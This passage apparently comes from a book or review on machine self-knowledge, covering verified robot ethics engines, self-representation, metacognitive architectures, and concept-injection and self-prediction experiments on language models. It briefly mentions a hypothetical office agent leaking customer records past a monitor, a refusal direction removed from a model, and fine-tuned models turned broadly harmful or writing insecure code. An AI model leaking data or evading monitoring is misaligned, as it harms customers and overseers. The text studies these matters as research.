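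Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, scrutinised a consequence engine by model checking, in which a computer works through everything that a program could do. They rebuilt the engine with tools for belief-desire-intention agents and ranked those whose safety mattered, with people above the robot. For each possible action a, the engine adds up how bad the predicted outcomes are for people:

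S(a, people) = Σ f(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o that the simulation predicts for people if the robot does a, and f(o) is the severity of each outcome. The engine keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then applies the same filter to those actions with the robot's own outcomes.

Winfield's group had suggested a severity of 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. Suppose the robot would stay safe if it carried on, but a person would fall into the hole. If it intervened, it would collide with the person. The totals for the person are 10 if the robot carries on and 4 if it intervenes, so the engine keeps only the intervention. The robot's own safety matters only when several actions are equally good for people.

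Model checking needs a finite number of possible situations, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares, with the hole in the middle. At every step, each of two people had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal. They couldn't prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. But they proved that if the robot believed that either person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that this person had fallen in.

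This guarantee applies to a program's beliefs in a very small world. In the grid, the robot never happened to face two people it could have reached equally well, so the proof doesn't cover the dilemma in which the physical robots dithered. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) adds that verification involved converting the robots' numerical scoring into logical reasoning about who suffers and how badly. The researchers therefore verified a reconstruction of the robots' software.

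### A robot that hears itself

*Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that works out a fact about itself in a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Three robots each receive one of five pills. Three of the pills are harmless, and two make a robot unable to speak. Two robots get the silencing pills and the third gets a harmless one, but none of them can tell which kind it has taken. A tester asks each robot which pill it received, and an answer counts only if the robot can prove it.

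The researchers staged this with three Nao robots. They muted two, then tapped each of the three on the head in place of giving it a pill. When the tester asked the question, each robot tried to prove that it hadn't taken a silencing pill, failed, and tried to say "I don't know". Only the unmuted robot made a sound. It recorded that it had spoken and tried the proof again. Because a robot that has taken a silencing pill can't speak afterwards, it concluded that it hadn't taken one and said, "Sorry, I know now!"

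The muted robots couldn't have used the same rule to reach an answer, because it doesn't imply that a silent robot has taken a silencing pill. The robots' logic also has operators for intention and obligation, so in principle it could express norms, although the puzzle involves none.

News reports credited the robots with a degree of self-consciousness. *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), from the REINS research project at Utrecht University, calls this a gross exaggeration, because the robots only had to reason correctly and remember what they had said. Bringsjord himself believes that no machine can be conscious, and describes the work as engineering robots to pass tests.

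The robot's conclusion counts as self-knowledge on an account like Carruthers's, because it is true and the robot reached it by interpreting its own behaviour. But the robot had no advantage over an outsider, since a tester who heard the same voice and knew the same rule could have drawn the same conclusion.

The hardest step is recognising that the voice is one's own. In a simulated version of the test, Bringsjord and colleagues skipped this step by having the software give the robot a ready-made formula stating that it had said "I don't know". The physical robot did hear itself, but they don't explain how it knew that the voice was its own.

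### What makes a representation one about oneself?

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper who was making a mess, until he realised that the sugar was coming from his own trolley. In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis ask what a robot, JP-B4, would need to discover that it is the one leaking oil.

Storing the belief "I am leaking oil" doesn't guarantee that the robot JP-B4 will get itself repaired. Suppose its rule is that a leaking robot needs repair, and its repair procedure is to find the robot named in the belief, grab it and tow it to the workshop. JP-B4 will then search for a robot called "I" and report that it can't find one. If the procedure instead has the robot drive to the workshop when the name is "JP-B4", the belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil" gets it there. Anderson and Perlis imagine that JP-B4 uses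 the word "I" flawlessly in conversation, while only the token "JP-B4" affects where it goes.

They conclude that a token is a self-representation for an agent if it meets three conditions. The agent must use the token to represent something, the token must represent that agent, and whenever the agent sets out to do something to what the token represents, it must do the same thing to itself. "The only bearded philosopher in the market" might meet the first two conditions for Perry, but it fails the third because intending to stop the bearded philosopher wouldn't make him stop his own trolley.

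The agent also has to file information about itself under the right token. It can't always do this by recognising a description, since it would first have to know that the description fitted it. Anderson and Perlis propose building the connection in. Sensors in a robot's joints measure only that robot's limbs, so the robot can file their readings under its own token, "JP-B4", without judging whose limbs they are. If it then sees oil coming from where its sensors locate its elbow, it can conclude that JP-B4 is leaking.

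The office agent would face the same problem if the company ran several copies of it with a shared log. An entry saying "Agent 3 sent a customer record to a supplier" is of little use to agent 3 unless it files the entry under the token that its own norms and intentions use. Otherwise it might report agent 3 to the IT department, not recognizing that it is agent 3, and keep sending records. The nearest thing to a joint sensor would be a log that receives commands only from this agent. If Anderson and Perlis are right, a language model's correct use of "I" is weak evidence that it has a token linking its records to its norms and intentions.

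### What metacognitive architectures record

For over thirty years, AI researchers have been designing programs that keep records of their own thinking. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 of these designs. It includes only designs that keep time-ordered records of their own processing and can inspect them. It excludes those that only model a robot's body or describe the system's present state.

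The records range from step-by-step traces of reasoning to measures of arousal. Designers use them to find the causes of errors, repair faults and set new goals for learning. These uses are mainly meant to improve task performance, so with most of the records, an agent would need a further component to recognise that it had broken a norm.

Designers also have to decide which events an agent should store. The SOAR architecture stores episodes automatically, while Metacat stores only events that it rates as significant. The second policy would be risky for the office agent because it could omit the emails the agent most needs to re-examine, which are those the monitor wrongly passed as harmless.

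Just over half of the designs have a separate monitoring level above the ordinary one. Nearly a fifth instead use the same processes for both the task and the information about how it is going. Their designers often argue that if thinking needs a separate monitor, that monitor needs another, and so on without end. One system, SALS, stops at five layers. The regress is a practical problem for the office agent too, because a monitor can't tell from its self-model that the self-model is outdated.

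Nolte and colleagues found few shared standards. Researchers call the records "reasoning traces", "self-models" and "mental sensation", among other names, and for at least half of the designs the publications contained no information on evaluation. The review therefore shows many ways to build such a record, but gives much less evidence of how accurate the records are.

### Learning from correction

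In all these designs, someone decides in advance what the agent will monitor. Dorsch considers a social robot whose mind people shape much as they shape children's, a process called mindshaping. In the abstract of his chapter, he suggests that the robot might learn to represent psychological states, adapt its behaviour to changing norms, and develop self-directed mindreading and normative self-knowledge. He draws on research into cultural evolution and on naturalised intentionality, the attempt to explain scientifically how a state can be about something.

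For example, a robot in a care home might enter a resident's room without knocking, and she might tell it off. To learn more from this than "avoid that room", it would have to represent what she wanted and expected. If the staff later agreed that the robot should enter quietly at night, it would have to learn of the change from people's reactions. It could then apply both abilities to itself and conclude that it had assumed the resident was out, and that it should have knocked. If it knocked the next afternoon because it had concluded that it should, with nobody there to complain, it would be regulating itself by the norm.

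Dorsch argues that a robot could in this way regulate itself by norms to a degree typically reserved for humans, and so meet criteria for moral and legal personhood. The abstract describes this only as a possibility and doesn't list the criteria.

Each step could go wrong. The newcomer in Wynn and colleagues' experiment copied habits that nobody enforced, and the robot might do the same. It might also learn only to avoid complaints. The correction also has to last, which, if the robot runs on a language model, requires further training or a note saved by another program. A robot that saves "knock before entering" has in effect built a norm store, and that store may not influence its actions either.

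Dorsch advises caution even if the method worked. He argues that we would have to look after the welfare of a self-knowing agent, and that this would use up care we already owe to humans, other animals and the environment, which badly need it. He also warns that trying to cultivate moral responsibility in artificial agents could destabilise our moral practices. The argument about care depends on the claim that we would owe care to an agent with these abilities. Someone who thinks we owe care only to beings that can feel could reject that claim and still accept everything Dorsch says about self-regulation.

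### Inspecting and testing

With an explicit design, an engineer can open the norm store, read the rule about customer records and, if the agent's world is small enough, prove how the monitor will apply it. But a designer has to foresee what will matter, and Winfield's robots can take account of very little besides holes and collisions. Vanderelst and Winfield call the choice of ethical rules for robots a largely unsolved problem.

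An agent that has learned from people's corrections might cope with cases that nobody listed, such as a spreadsheet of birthdays. The engineer can't simply look up what it has learned, so she has to test it. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" that Anderson and colleagues advocate, which compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. Such a test could expose bad choices, but it wouldn't show whether the agent could have predicted its own choice or explained it correctly. To find that out, the engineer would also have to ask the agent about itself and check its answers against what it does.

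A company could combine the approaches by letting a language model propose emails and having an explicit monitor check them. But the monitor would probably need a second trained model to recognise customer records. The engineer could then prove that nothing labelled as a customer record leaves the company, but she would have to run tests to find out how often the second model mislabels customer records.

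## Can language models detect their own internal states?

A model's reports about its internal states are hard to check because nobody can say in general which pattern of activity counts as, for example, thinking about bread. Concept injection avoids this problem because the experimenter creates the state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic used this method to test models' self-reports. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment, criticised it and traced what happens inside a model during it.

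### How concept injection works

An experiment with the concept "bread" goes roughly like this.

1. The researchers compute a steering vector for bread at one layer, v = a(bread) − a(neutral), from the model's activity on text about bread and on neutral text.
2. They tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials. They fill in "Ok." as the model's reply.
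3. From just before the question onwards, they replace the hidden state at the chosen layer with h′ = h + αv. If the strength α is too low, nothing noticeable happens, and if it is too high, the model produces gibberish. In control trials they add nothing.
4. They ask, "Do you detect an injected thought?", and what the thought is about if so.
5. A second language model judges whether the answer is coherent, whether it claims detection, and whether it names the right concept.

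Correctly naming an injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than reporting that a thought was injected. Adding a bread vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question is, so a correct name may be an ordinary effect of steering. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett that a bread vector has no direct connection to the idea that someone has injected a thought. A model that writes "bread" and only then says it must have been injected may just have noticed an odd word in its own output, so Macar and colleagues didn't count such answers as successes.

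According to Macar and colleagues, when Lindsey injected a concept into the internal activity of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the models detected and named it in about 20 per cent of trials, and they almost never claimed to detect one in control trials. Only Anthropic can alter these models' internal activity, so other researchers have had to use models with public weights.

### Detecting that something is wrong, but not what

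In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 other nouns, and varied the layer and strength of the injection. This gave more than 61,000 injected trials on Qwen and 26,000 on Llama. The percentages below exclude incoherent answers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
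|---|---|---|
| Claims detection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Claims detection, worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Also names the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Claims detection with no injection | 0 of 30 trials | 0 of 50 trials |

Lindsey's 20 per cent corresponds to the third row, because he counted only answers that did both. The false-alarm rates in the last row are uncertain because they come from few trials. With no false alarms in 30 trials, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent, and with none in 50 it could be about 6 per cent.

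When Qwen claimed to have detected a concept and named a specific wrong one, its answer was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8 per cent). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 per cent. "Apple" seems to be Qwen's default example of a word, since Qwen gives it a probability of 97 per cent when simply asked to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01 per cent, and Lederman and Mahowald don't know why "apple" is still such a common answer from Llama after an injection.

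The researchers infer that the models detect an injection without access to its content. If detection involved reading the injected concept, a model that missed "boulders" should tend to say something close to it, such as "cliffs". Instead, the wrong answers were common, concrete and pleasant words. This argument needs care because the judge was told to count any related word as correct, so "cliffs" would not have appeared among the wrong answers. But even by this lenient standard, neither model named the concept in more than 14 per cent of trials at any layer.

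On this account, a model names the concept correctly because steering eventually pushes the word into its answer. Three further experiments tested this explanation.

In the first, the researchers replaced the "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the word for the concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer in both models. At layer 35, for example, Qwen's correct naming rose from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 points at any layer. Neither model claimed to detect anything when the odd word was there but the researchers injected nothing, so the models were not just reacting to something strange in the conversation.

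They then stopped the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen began to answer. Qwen claimed to detect an injection about as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been at later layers. Detection apparently depends on what happens while the model reads the question, and naming the concept seems to depend more on continued injection during the answer.

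The timing supports the same conclusion. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. The right concept appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after 43 words when it was at layer 35. In many answers, the first token already showed whether the model was claiming detection.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people notice a real effect and then make up an explanation for it. However, another group found that a model's stored activity still carries information about the injected concept after the injection stops. Lederman and Mahowald accept this, but point out that information can remain in a model without being available to whatever produces its self-reports.

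### Would the model say yes to anything?

Injecting a concept disturbs the model, which might simply make it say yes more often. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald asked both models 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, while injecting the concepts that each model detected most often. The injections made little difference to most of the answers, but Qwen claimed a special interest in fruit in 22.7 per cent of trials, which may be related to its tendency to say "apple".

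The models did worse on questions that resembled the original experiment. The researchers told Qwen they would give it the sensation of having hands in half of the trials, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. At one of the settings where its reports of injected thoughts looked most credible, it said yes 29 per cent of the time. With the same wording and setting, it agreed in 16.3 per cent of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It never agreed to this without an injection. Qwen claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, but whatever caused these claims probably also caused some of its correct detections.

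In one control, the model read a transcript of the experiment with another model and had to say, with no evidence either way, whether that other model had received an injection. When the researchers injected a vector into the first model, at many layers it said yes about the other model as often as it did about itself. For injections at those layers, the model's reports about itself may reflect only a tendency to say yes to questions about injected thoughts.

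At other layers, Qwen answered yes about itself much more often than about the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. They later noticed that the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they asked about Qwen itself in an equally long prompt, written as a transcript of a conversation it had taken part in, the gap largely disappeared. When they used a short prompt to ask about another model, called "Chat", Qwen answered yes far more often than with the long prompt, though in many cases still significantly less often than about itself. They still think the models detect injections at some layers, but are less confident that this shows direct access.

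Victor Godet, whose work Macar and colleagues discuss, also found mixed evidence. In Mistral-22B, injection shifted answers towards yes about as much on unrelated questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, as on the question about injected thoughts. But he also found above-chance detection in a task that didn't require a yes or no, which a tendency to say yes can't explain.

### An injected thought or an odd prompt?

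Even a model that passed all these controls might not be monitoring itself. A model that reports a thought in every injected trial and in no control trial may have represented the fact that someone altered its activity, or it may only have registered that its current state is unusual. In Lindsey's design, both are true in exactly the same trials, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model was monitoring itself or only detecting an anomaly.

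Singh and colleagues separated the two explanations with a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". The prompt begins with statements that the model is obsessed with, say, sushi and must relate everything it says to sushi, but nobody adds a vector. A model that monitors its hidden states for tampering should distinguish this from an injection, while one that only reacts to anything unusual may report an injection in both cases.

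They first gave the models only Lindsey's two options, an injected thought or nothing. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Results for three other models show how much the pattern varies. The figures are the percentages of trials in which each model reported an injected thought.

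| Model | Nothing done | Vector injected | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the researchers had changed only its prompt. But this version of the test is a little unfair, because neither answer option describes a manipulated prompt, and "injected thought" is arguably the closer of the two.

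Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, prompt manipulation. With one wording of the task, Llama-3.1-70B answered "injection" in 40 per cent of injected trials and "prompt manipulation" in 38 per cent, so it usually reported an intervention but chose the wrong one almost as often as the right one. In gaslight trials, it answered correctly only 28 per cent of the time and most often answered that nothing had happened. No model that reproduced Lindsey's result with two options could reliably distinguish injection from prompt manipulation with three.

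The experiment has a possible weakness. Singh and colleagues reported each model's results at the layer and strength where it detected injections best, and that layer was always one of the first eight. For Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, it was layer 2. That early in the network, adding a vector for sushi may not be very different from changing the words the model reads, which would make the two interventions harder to distinguish. Lederman and Mahowald, by contrast, injected at layer 20 or later.

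Singh and colleagues conclude only that success with two options isn't evidence that a model monitors interventions on its hidden states, not that models can't introspect. They note that a model that really does monitor its states might know what state it was in without knowing what caused it, and would then fail their test. A model might also pass by learning the typical signature of an added vector, without representing its own states at all.

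### What happens between the injection and the answer

Researchers can also look for the process that produces the report. Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, did this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a model with 62 layers and public weights. When they injected each of 500 concepts at layer 37, the model detected about 39 per cent of the injections, with no false alarms.

The researchers first checked that the model wasn't claiming to detect injections as an excuse to talk about the injected concept. In one version of the prompt, they told the model it would be rewarded for detecting an injection and penalized for mentioning any concept. It still detected a moderate share of injections without false alarms.

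Next, they tested whether some concept vectors happen to push the model towards the word "yes". If so, reversing the vector should push it away from "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3 per cent of the pairs, both directions led the model to report a thought. A single "yes" direction can't explain these results, though it could still explain part of the detection rate.

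They then traced the process through the layers. Each layer has a component called an MLP, which processes the vector at each position separately. They broke down the MLPs' activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a certain kind of text, and found that two groups of features mattered.

Features in the first group, called gates, promote the answer "No". They are most active when nothing has been injected and become less active when a strong vector is added in either direction. The most important ones are in layer 45 and later. When the researchers set the top-ranked gates back to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent, although the injected vector was still there. When they instead gave the gates the values they have during an injection, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1 per cent of trials with no injection.

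Evidence carriers, the second group, are mostly in the layers just after the injection. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Of the hundreds of thousands of carriers, some are specific to a concept, such as features for geological terms when the vector stands for granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of direction in informal text. No small group of them is essential, but resetting all the carriers that feed the most important gate roughly doubled its activity.

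Gemma answers "No" by default and reports a thought when enough disturbances together switch that default off. Naming the concept relies mostly on different mechanisms in later layers. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detection and naming are largely separate, although some detection features respond to particular concepts.

Learning to predict text doesn't produce the circuit on its own. Before its chat training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues examined OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. Fine-tuning on good example answers left it with many false alarms. These almost vanished at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Training on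 only the better answers didn't have this effect, and neither did training on pairs in shuffled order. No particular topic in the training data was necessary. The researchers don't know why learning from comparisons produces a detector.

Chat training may also hide some of the ability, because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activity that underlies its refusals, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They also used 400 concepts to train a single vector that was always present in the model. On 100 other concepts, it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. They think the vector amplified an ability the model already had, because the same parts of the model remained important. Singh and colleagues caution that this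 kind of training may instead give a model a new mechanism for the task.

Lederman and Mahowald found another sign that models' answers leave out some of what the models register. They examined trials in which the models answered that they had detected nothing, and estimated, layer by layer, which answer the activity favoured. In the middle layers, the injection had often greatly raised the odds of "yes" relative to "no", but the later layers suppressed this increase. The injection didn't raise the odds of "yes" in this way on ordinary questions whose correct answer was no.

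### What an outsider can work out

In injection experiments, a model has an advantage over anyone who can see only the conversation, because the question looks the same whether or not there is an injection. Other experiments try to show that models can read states that arise during normal processing. This is hard to show because the text a model has just read may reveal its state.

In one such experiment, Ji-An and colleagues have a language model read short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They calculate a score from the model's hidden states and use the score to sort the sentences into two labelled groups. They then show the model labelled examples and ask it to predict the label of a new sentence. Because the labels come from the model's own activity, the researchers take success as evidence that the model is monitoring that activity.

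But the score may reflect the meaning of the sentence. Some of the labels came from a probe trained to detect ethical violations, so a model could predict them by judging whether the action was wrong. Singh and colleagues trained the probe on shuffled ethical labels. The resulting score still came from the hidden states, but no longer matched the moral content of the sentences. A model that could read its own states should still have been able to predict it. Instead, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and 70B fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

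Other labels were based on the main direction in which the hidden states varied. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the word vectors that enter the model's first layer. The classifier did at least as well as the model, though it had no access to the later hidden states from which the labels came.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. A model might read that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, although it had learned that the manufacturer was Nissan. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly each answer showed up in the model's hidden states, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. For the answer it had learned, Llama 3 70B predicted the level correctly 46 per cent of the time. A classifier that saw only two names, with no indication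 that they conflicted, was right about 50 per cent of the time. Gemma 3 27B got 48 per cent, and the classifier got 55 to 57. These results show that the task can be done this well without any access to the model's beliefs. They don't show that the classifiers were better at it, because the classifiers had more examples to learn from than the models did. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers were picking up on how common the names are.

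In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) looked for privileged information in a more practical setting, predicting whether a model is about to answer a question correctly. They trained classifiers on the model's hidden states at the end of the question, before it had answered, rather than asking the model. They trained other classifiers to predict the same model's success from a different model's hidden states on the same question. If a model's own hidden states contain privileged information, the first classifiers should do better.

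One study compared Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Over all the questions, a model's own hidden states gave no general advantage in predicting whether it would answer correctly. Gemma's states predicted its success on factual questions slightly better than the other models' states did, but Gemma's were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' success. This suggests that Gemma represents questions better, rather than that it has special knowledge of itself.

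However, the comparison may have hidden a real difference, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics problems. Activity in Llama that predicts it will get an obscure date wrong is therefore also a good predictor that Qwen will. Ashuach and colleagues kept the same classifiers but compared them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

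On these questions, a model's own states had a small, statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. When a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, was added, most of the advantages were between 0.015 and 0.034, and Qwen-3-32B had none on one of the three sets. The advantage appeared after the early layers and grew with depth, which would fit a signal about whether the model has retrieved a fact. In mathematics, a model's own states gave no advantage even where the models disagreed, perhaps because the difficulty lies in the problem and any capable model can recognise it.

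The selection of questions probably makes the factual advantage look larger than it would be in use. When two models disagree, a sign that the other model will succeed is always misleading about the first, which puts the outside classifier at a disadvantage. Over all questions, using another model's hidden states instead of the model's own would lose little or no accuracy. Even where the privileged information exists, these experiments don't show that a model can report it.

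### Which tests the results pass

The four tests of self-knowledge are whether a report is accurate, whether it depends on the state it describes, whether an outsider could do as well, and whether the system represents the state as its own. An outsider is someone who sees only the text, except in the last row, where it is a classifier that uses another model's hidden states.

| Result | Accurate? | Depends on the state? | Better than an outsider? | Second-order? |
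|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude detects and names a concept | In about a fifth of injected trials | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 405B detect an injection | Partly: few or no false alarms, many misses | Yes, at some layers | Yes, at those layers | Not shown |
| The same models name the concept | Rarely | Yes, but probably through steering | Yes, when right | Not shown |
| Gemma detects an injection | Partly: no false alarms, many misses | Yes, through a known circuit | Yes | Not shown |
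| Models tell an injection from a gaslight prompt | No | Weakly at best | Not shown | Not shown |
| Models predict labels based on their hidden states | Above chance | Not shown | No | Not shown |
| Classifiers predict whether a model will be right | Above chance, but there is no self-report | Not tested | Only on factual questions where models disagree | Not tested |

The circuit in Gemma comes closest to passing the last test, since detection is at least partly separate from the processes that name the concept. But the circuit could be an elaborate version of Singh and colleagues' threshold rule, which prints a sentence about altered activity whenever a vector is too large. Its gates stop promoting "No" when enough features are disturbed, and they could do this without representing anything as a state of the model.

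Singh and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would make self-monitoring more plausible. A feature that represents abnormal processing should respond to different kinds of abnormality, not just to added vectors. It should also respond to the abnormality itself rather than to a side effect, such as a larger vector. Finally, the model should put the information to further use, such as expressing more doubt or checking its answer. The experiments on Gemma provide little evidence of this last kind. When Macar and colleagues asked Gemma and Qwen3-235B whether they noticed anything unusual, without explaining injections, both models detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms.

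## Do language models know how they themselves behave?

A model might fail to detect most injected concepts and still know that it tends to back down when a user disagrees with it. Knowledge of its own behavior matters more for the office agent, because its sentence about customer records is about what it does across many conversations. This knowledge is also easier to check, because researchers can ask a model how it would behave in a situation, put it in that situation, and compare its answer with what it does.

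### Predicting a single response

The best-known positive result comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model an unfinished phrase, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked what the second character of its response would be. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". Other questions asked whether its next number would be even, or whether it would pick the more profitable of two business options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

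Before any special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and its accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Another model might learn just as much from the same examples, so they also trained models to predict each other. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, managed only 31.8 per cent. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 per cent accuracy, well below GPT-4o's 49.4 per cent for itself. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap can't come from one of them being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap either, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000.

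A further experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. On prompts where its response had changed, its predictions matched the new response 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent, so it had not simply memorised facts about how it used to behave.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, with the middle layers computing the response ("Fuji") and later layers extracting the requested feature ("u"). This would explain why the models did no better than the guesser at predicting features of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. A model may be unable to compose a whole review before producing its first word.

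The advantage also disappeared for a disposition that users care about, whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" changes the model's answer. Llama's predictions about itself were right 74.5 per cent of the time, and those of GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, were right 76.5 per cent.

Another explanation for the advantage is that every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 open models' answers about grammar and likely next words with the probabilities they assigned to the text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of another model with nearly identical internal knowledge, so they gave no sign of privileged access. In the later, 2026 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey accepts that models predict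 themselves better than others do because they can use their own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think this shows any explicit awareness of their own processing.

If Llama predicts its responses by simulating itself, though, similarity is part of the explanation. A near-copy would predict Llama well because running the prompt through it would give nearly the same response. Llama would still have an advantage over any outsider without such a copy, but that advantage would have little practical value, because anyone who can ask Llama how it would respond to a prompt can usually just give it the prompt.

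### Describing a habit learned from examples

Self-simulation can't easily explain how a model describes a general habit, because no single response contains the habit. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a model that had learned to write insecure code could say, "The code I write is insecure." Training a model to behave a certain way can therefore change what it says about itself.

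*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that one rank-1 adapter, about the simplest adjustment this fine-tuning method allows, was enough to produce both a habit and the model's report of it. A single steering vector could reproduce the full effect on behaviour. The internal changes differed between kinds of habit, so they don't look like a general faculty of self-description.

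Models' self-reports can also change as their behaviour gets worse and then improves. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. These models rated themselves as more harmful than they had before, although the researchers showed them no examples of their misbehaviour. When further training reversed the harm, the ratings went back down.

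Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detail. They invented 100 shoppers with different preferences, such as Macbeth, who is choosing a flat. For each of five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, they drew a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100. Macbeth picks the option with the higher total

Σ ωᵢoᵢ,

where oᵢ is the option's score on attribute i. If his weight is 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, he likes small flats with high ceilings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 of each shopper's choices and never showed them the weights. They then estimated the weights that the models were using from thousands of new choices, and separately asked the models to imagine choosing as Macbeth and state how heavily they weighed each attribute.

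The table gives the correlation between the weights the models stated and the weights they used. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Model that states the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning from the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at stating other shoppers' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

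The first row rules out common sense as the main explanation, because an untrained copy of the model could barely guess the weights. The models also couldn't look back at their choices, since each question began a new conversation. Practice also helped with new shoppers. For these, the models had to rely on the preferences they already associated with such a character, and the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. But an outsider with the same common sense might also have done well with these shoppers.

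Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have separately taught the models to choose as he does and to say that he likes high ceilings. The models would then be recalling stored knowledge, as someone might remember being told that she is impatient. To distinguish this from introspection, researchers could change a model's choices without changing any stored description, and see whether its report changed.

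### Models without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without fine-tuning or written reasoning. The four tasks in their test suite, Introspect-Bench, require a model to predict a particular word of its coming response, predict which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length, identify which of five similar questions led to a response it gave, and write clues from which a fresh copy of itself must guess a secret word. On average, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did on the same tasks, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021).

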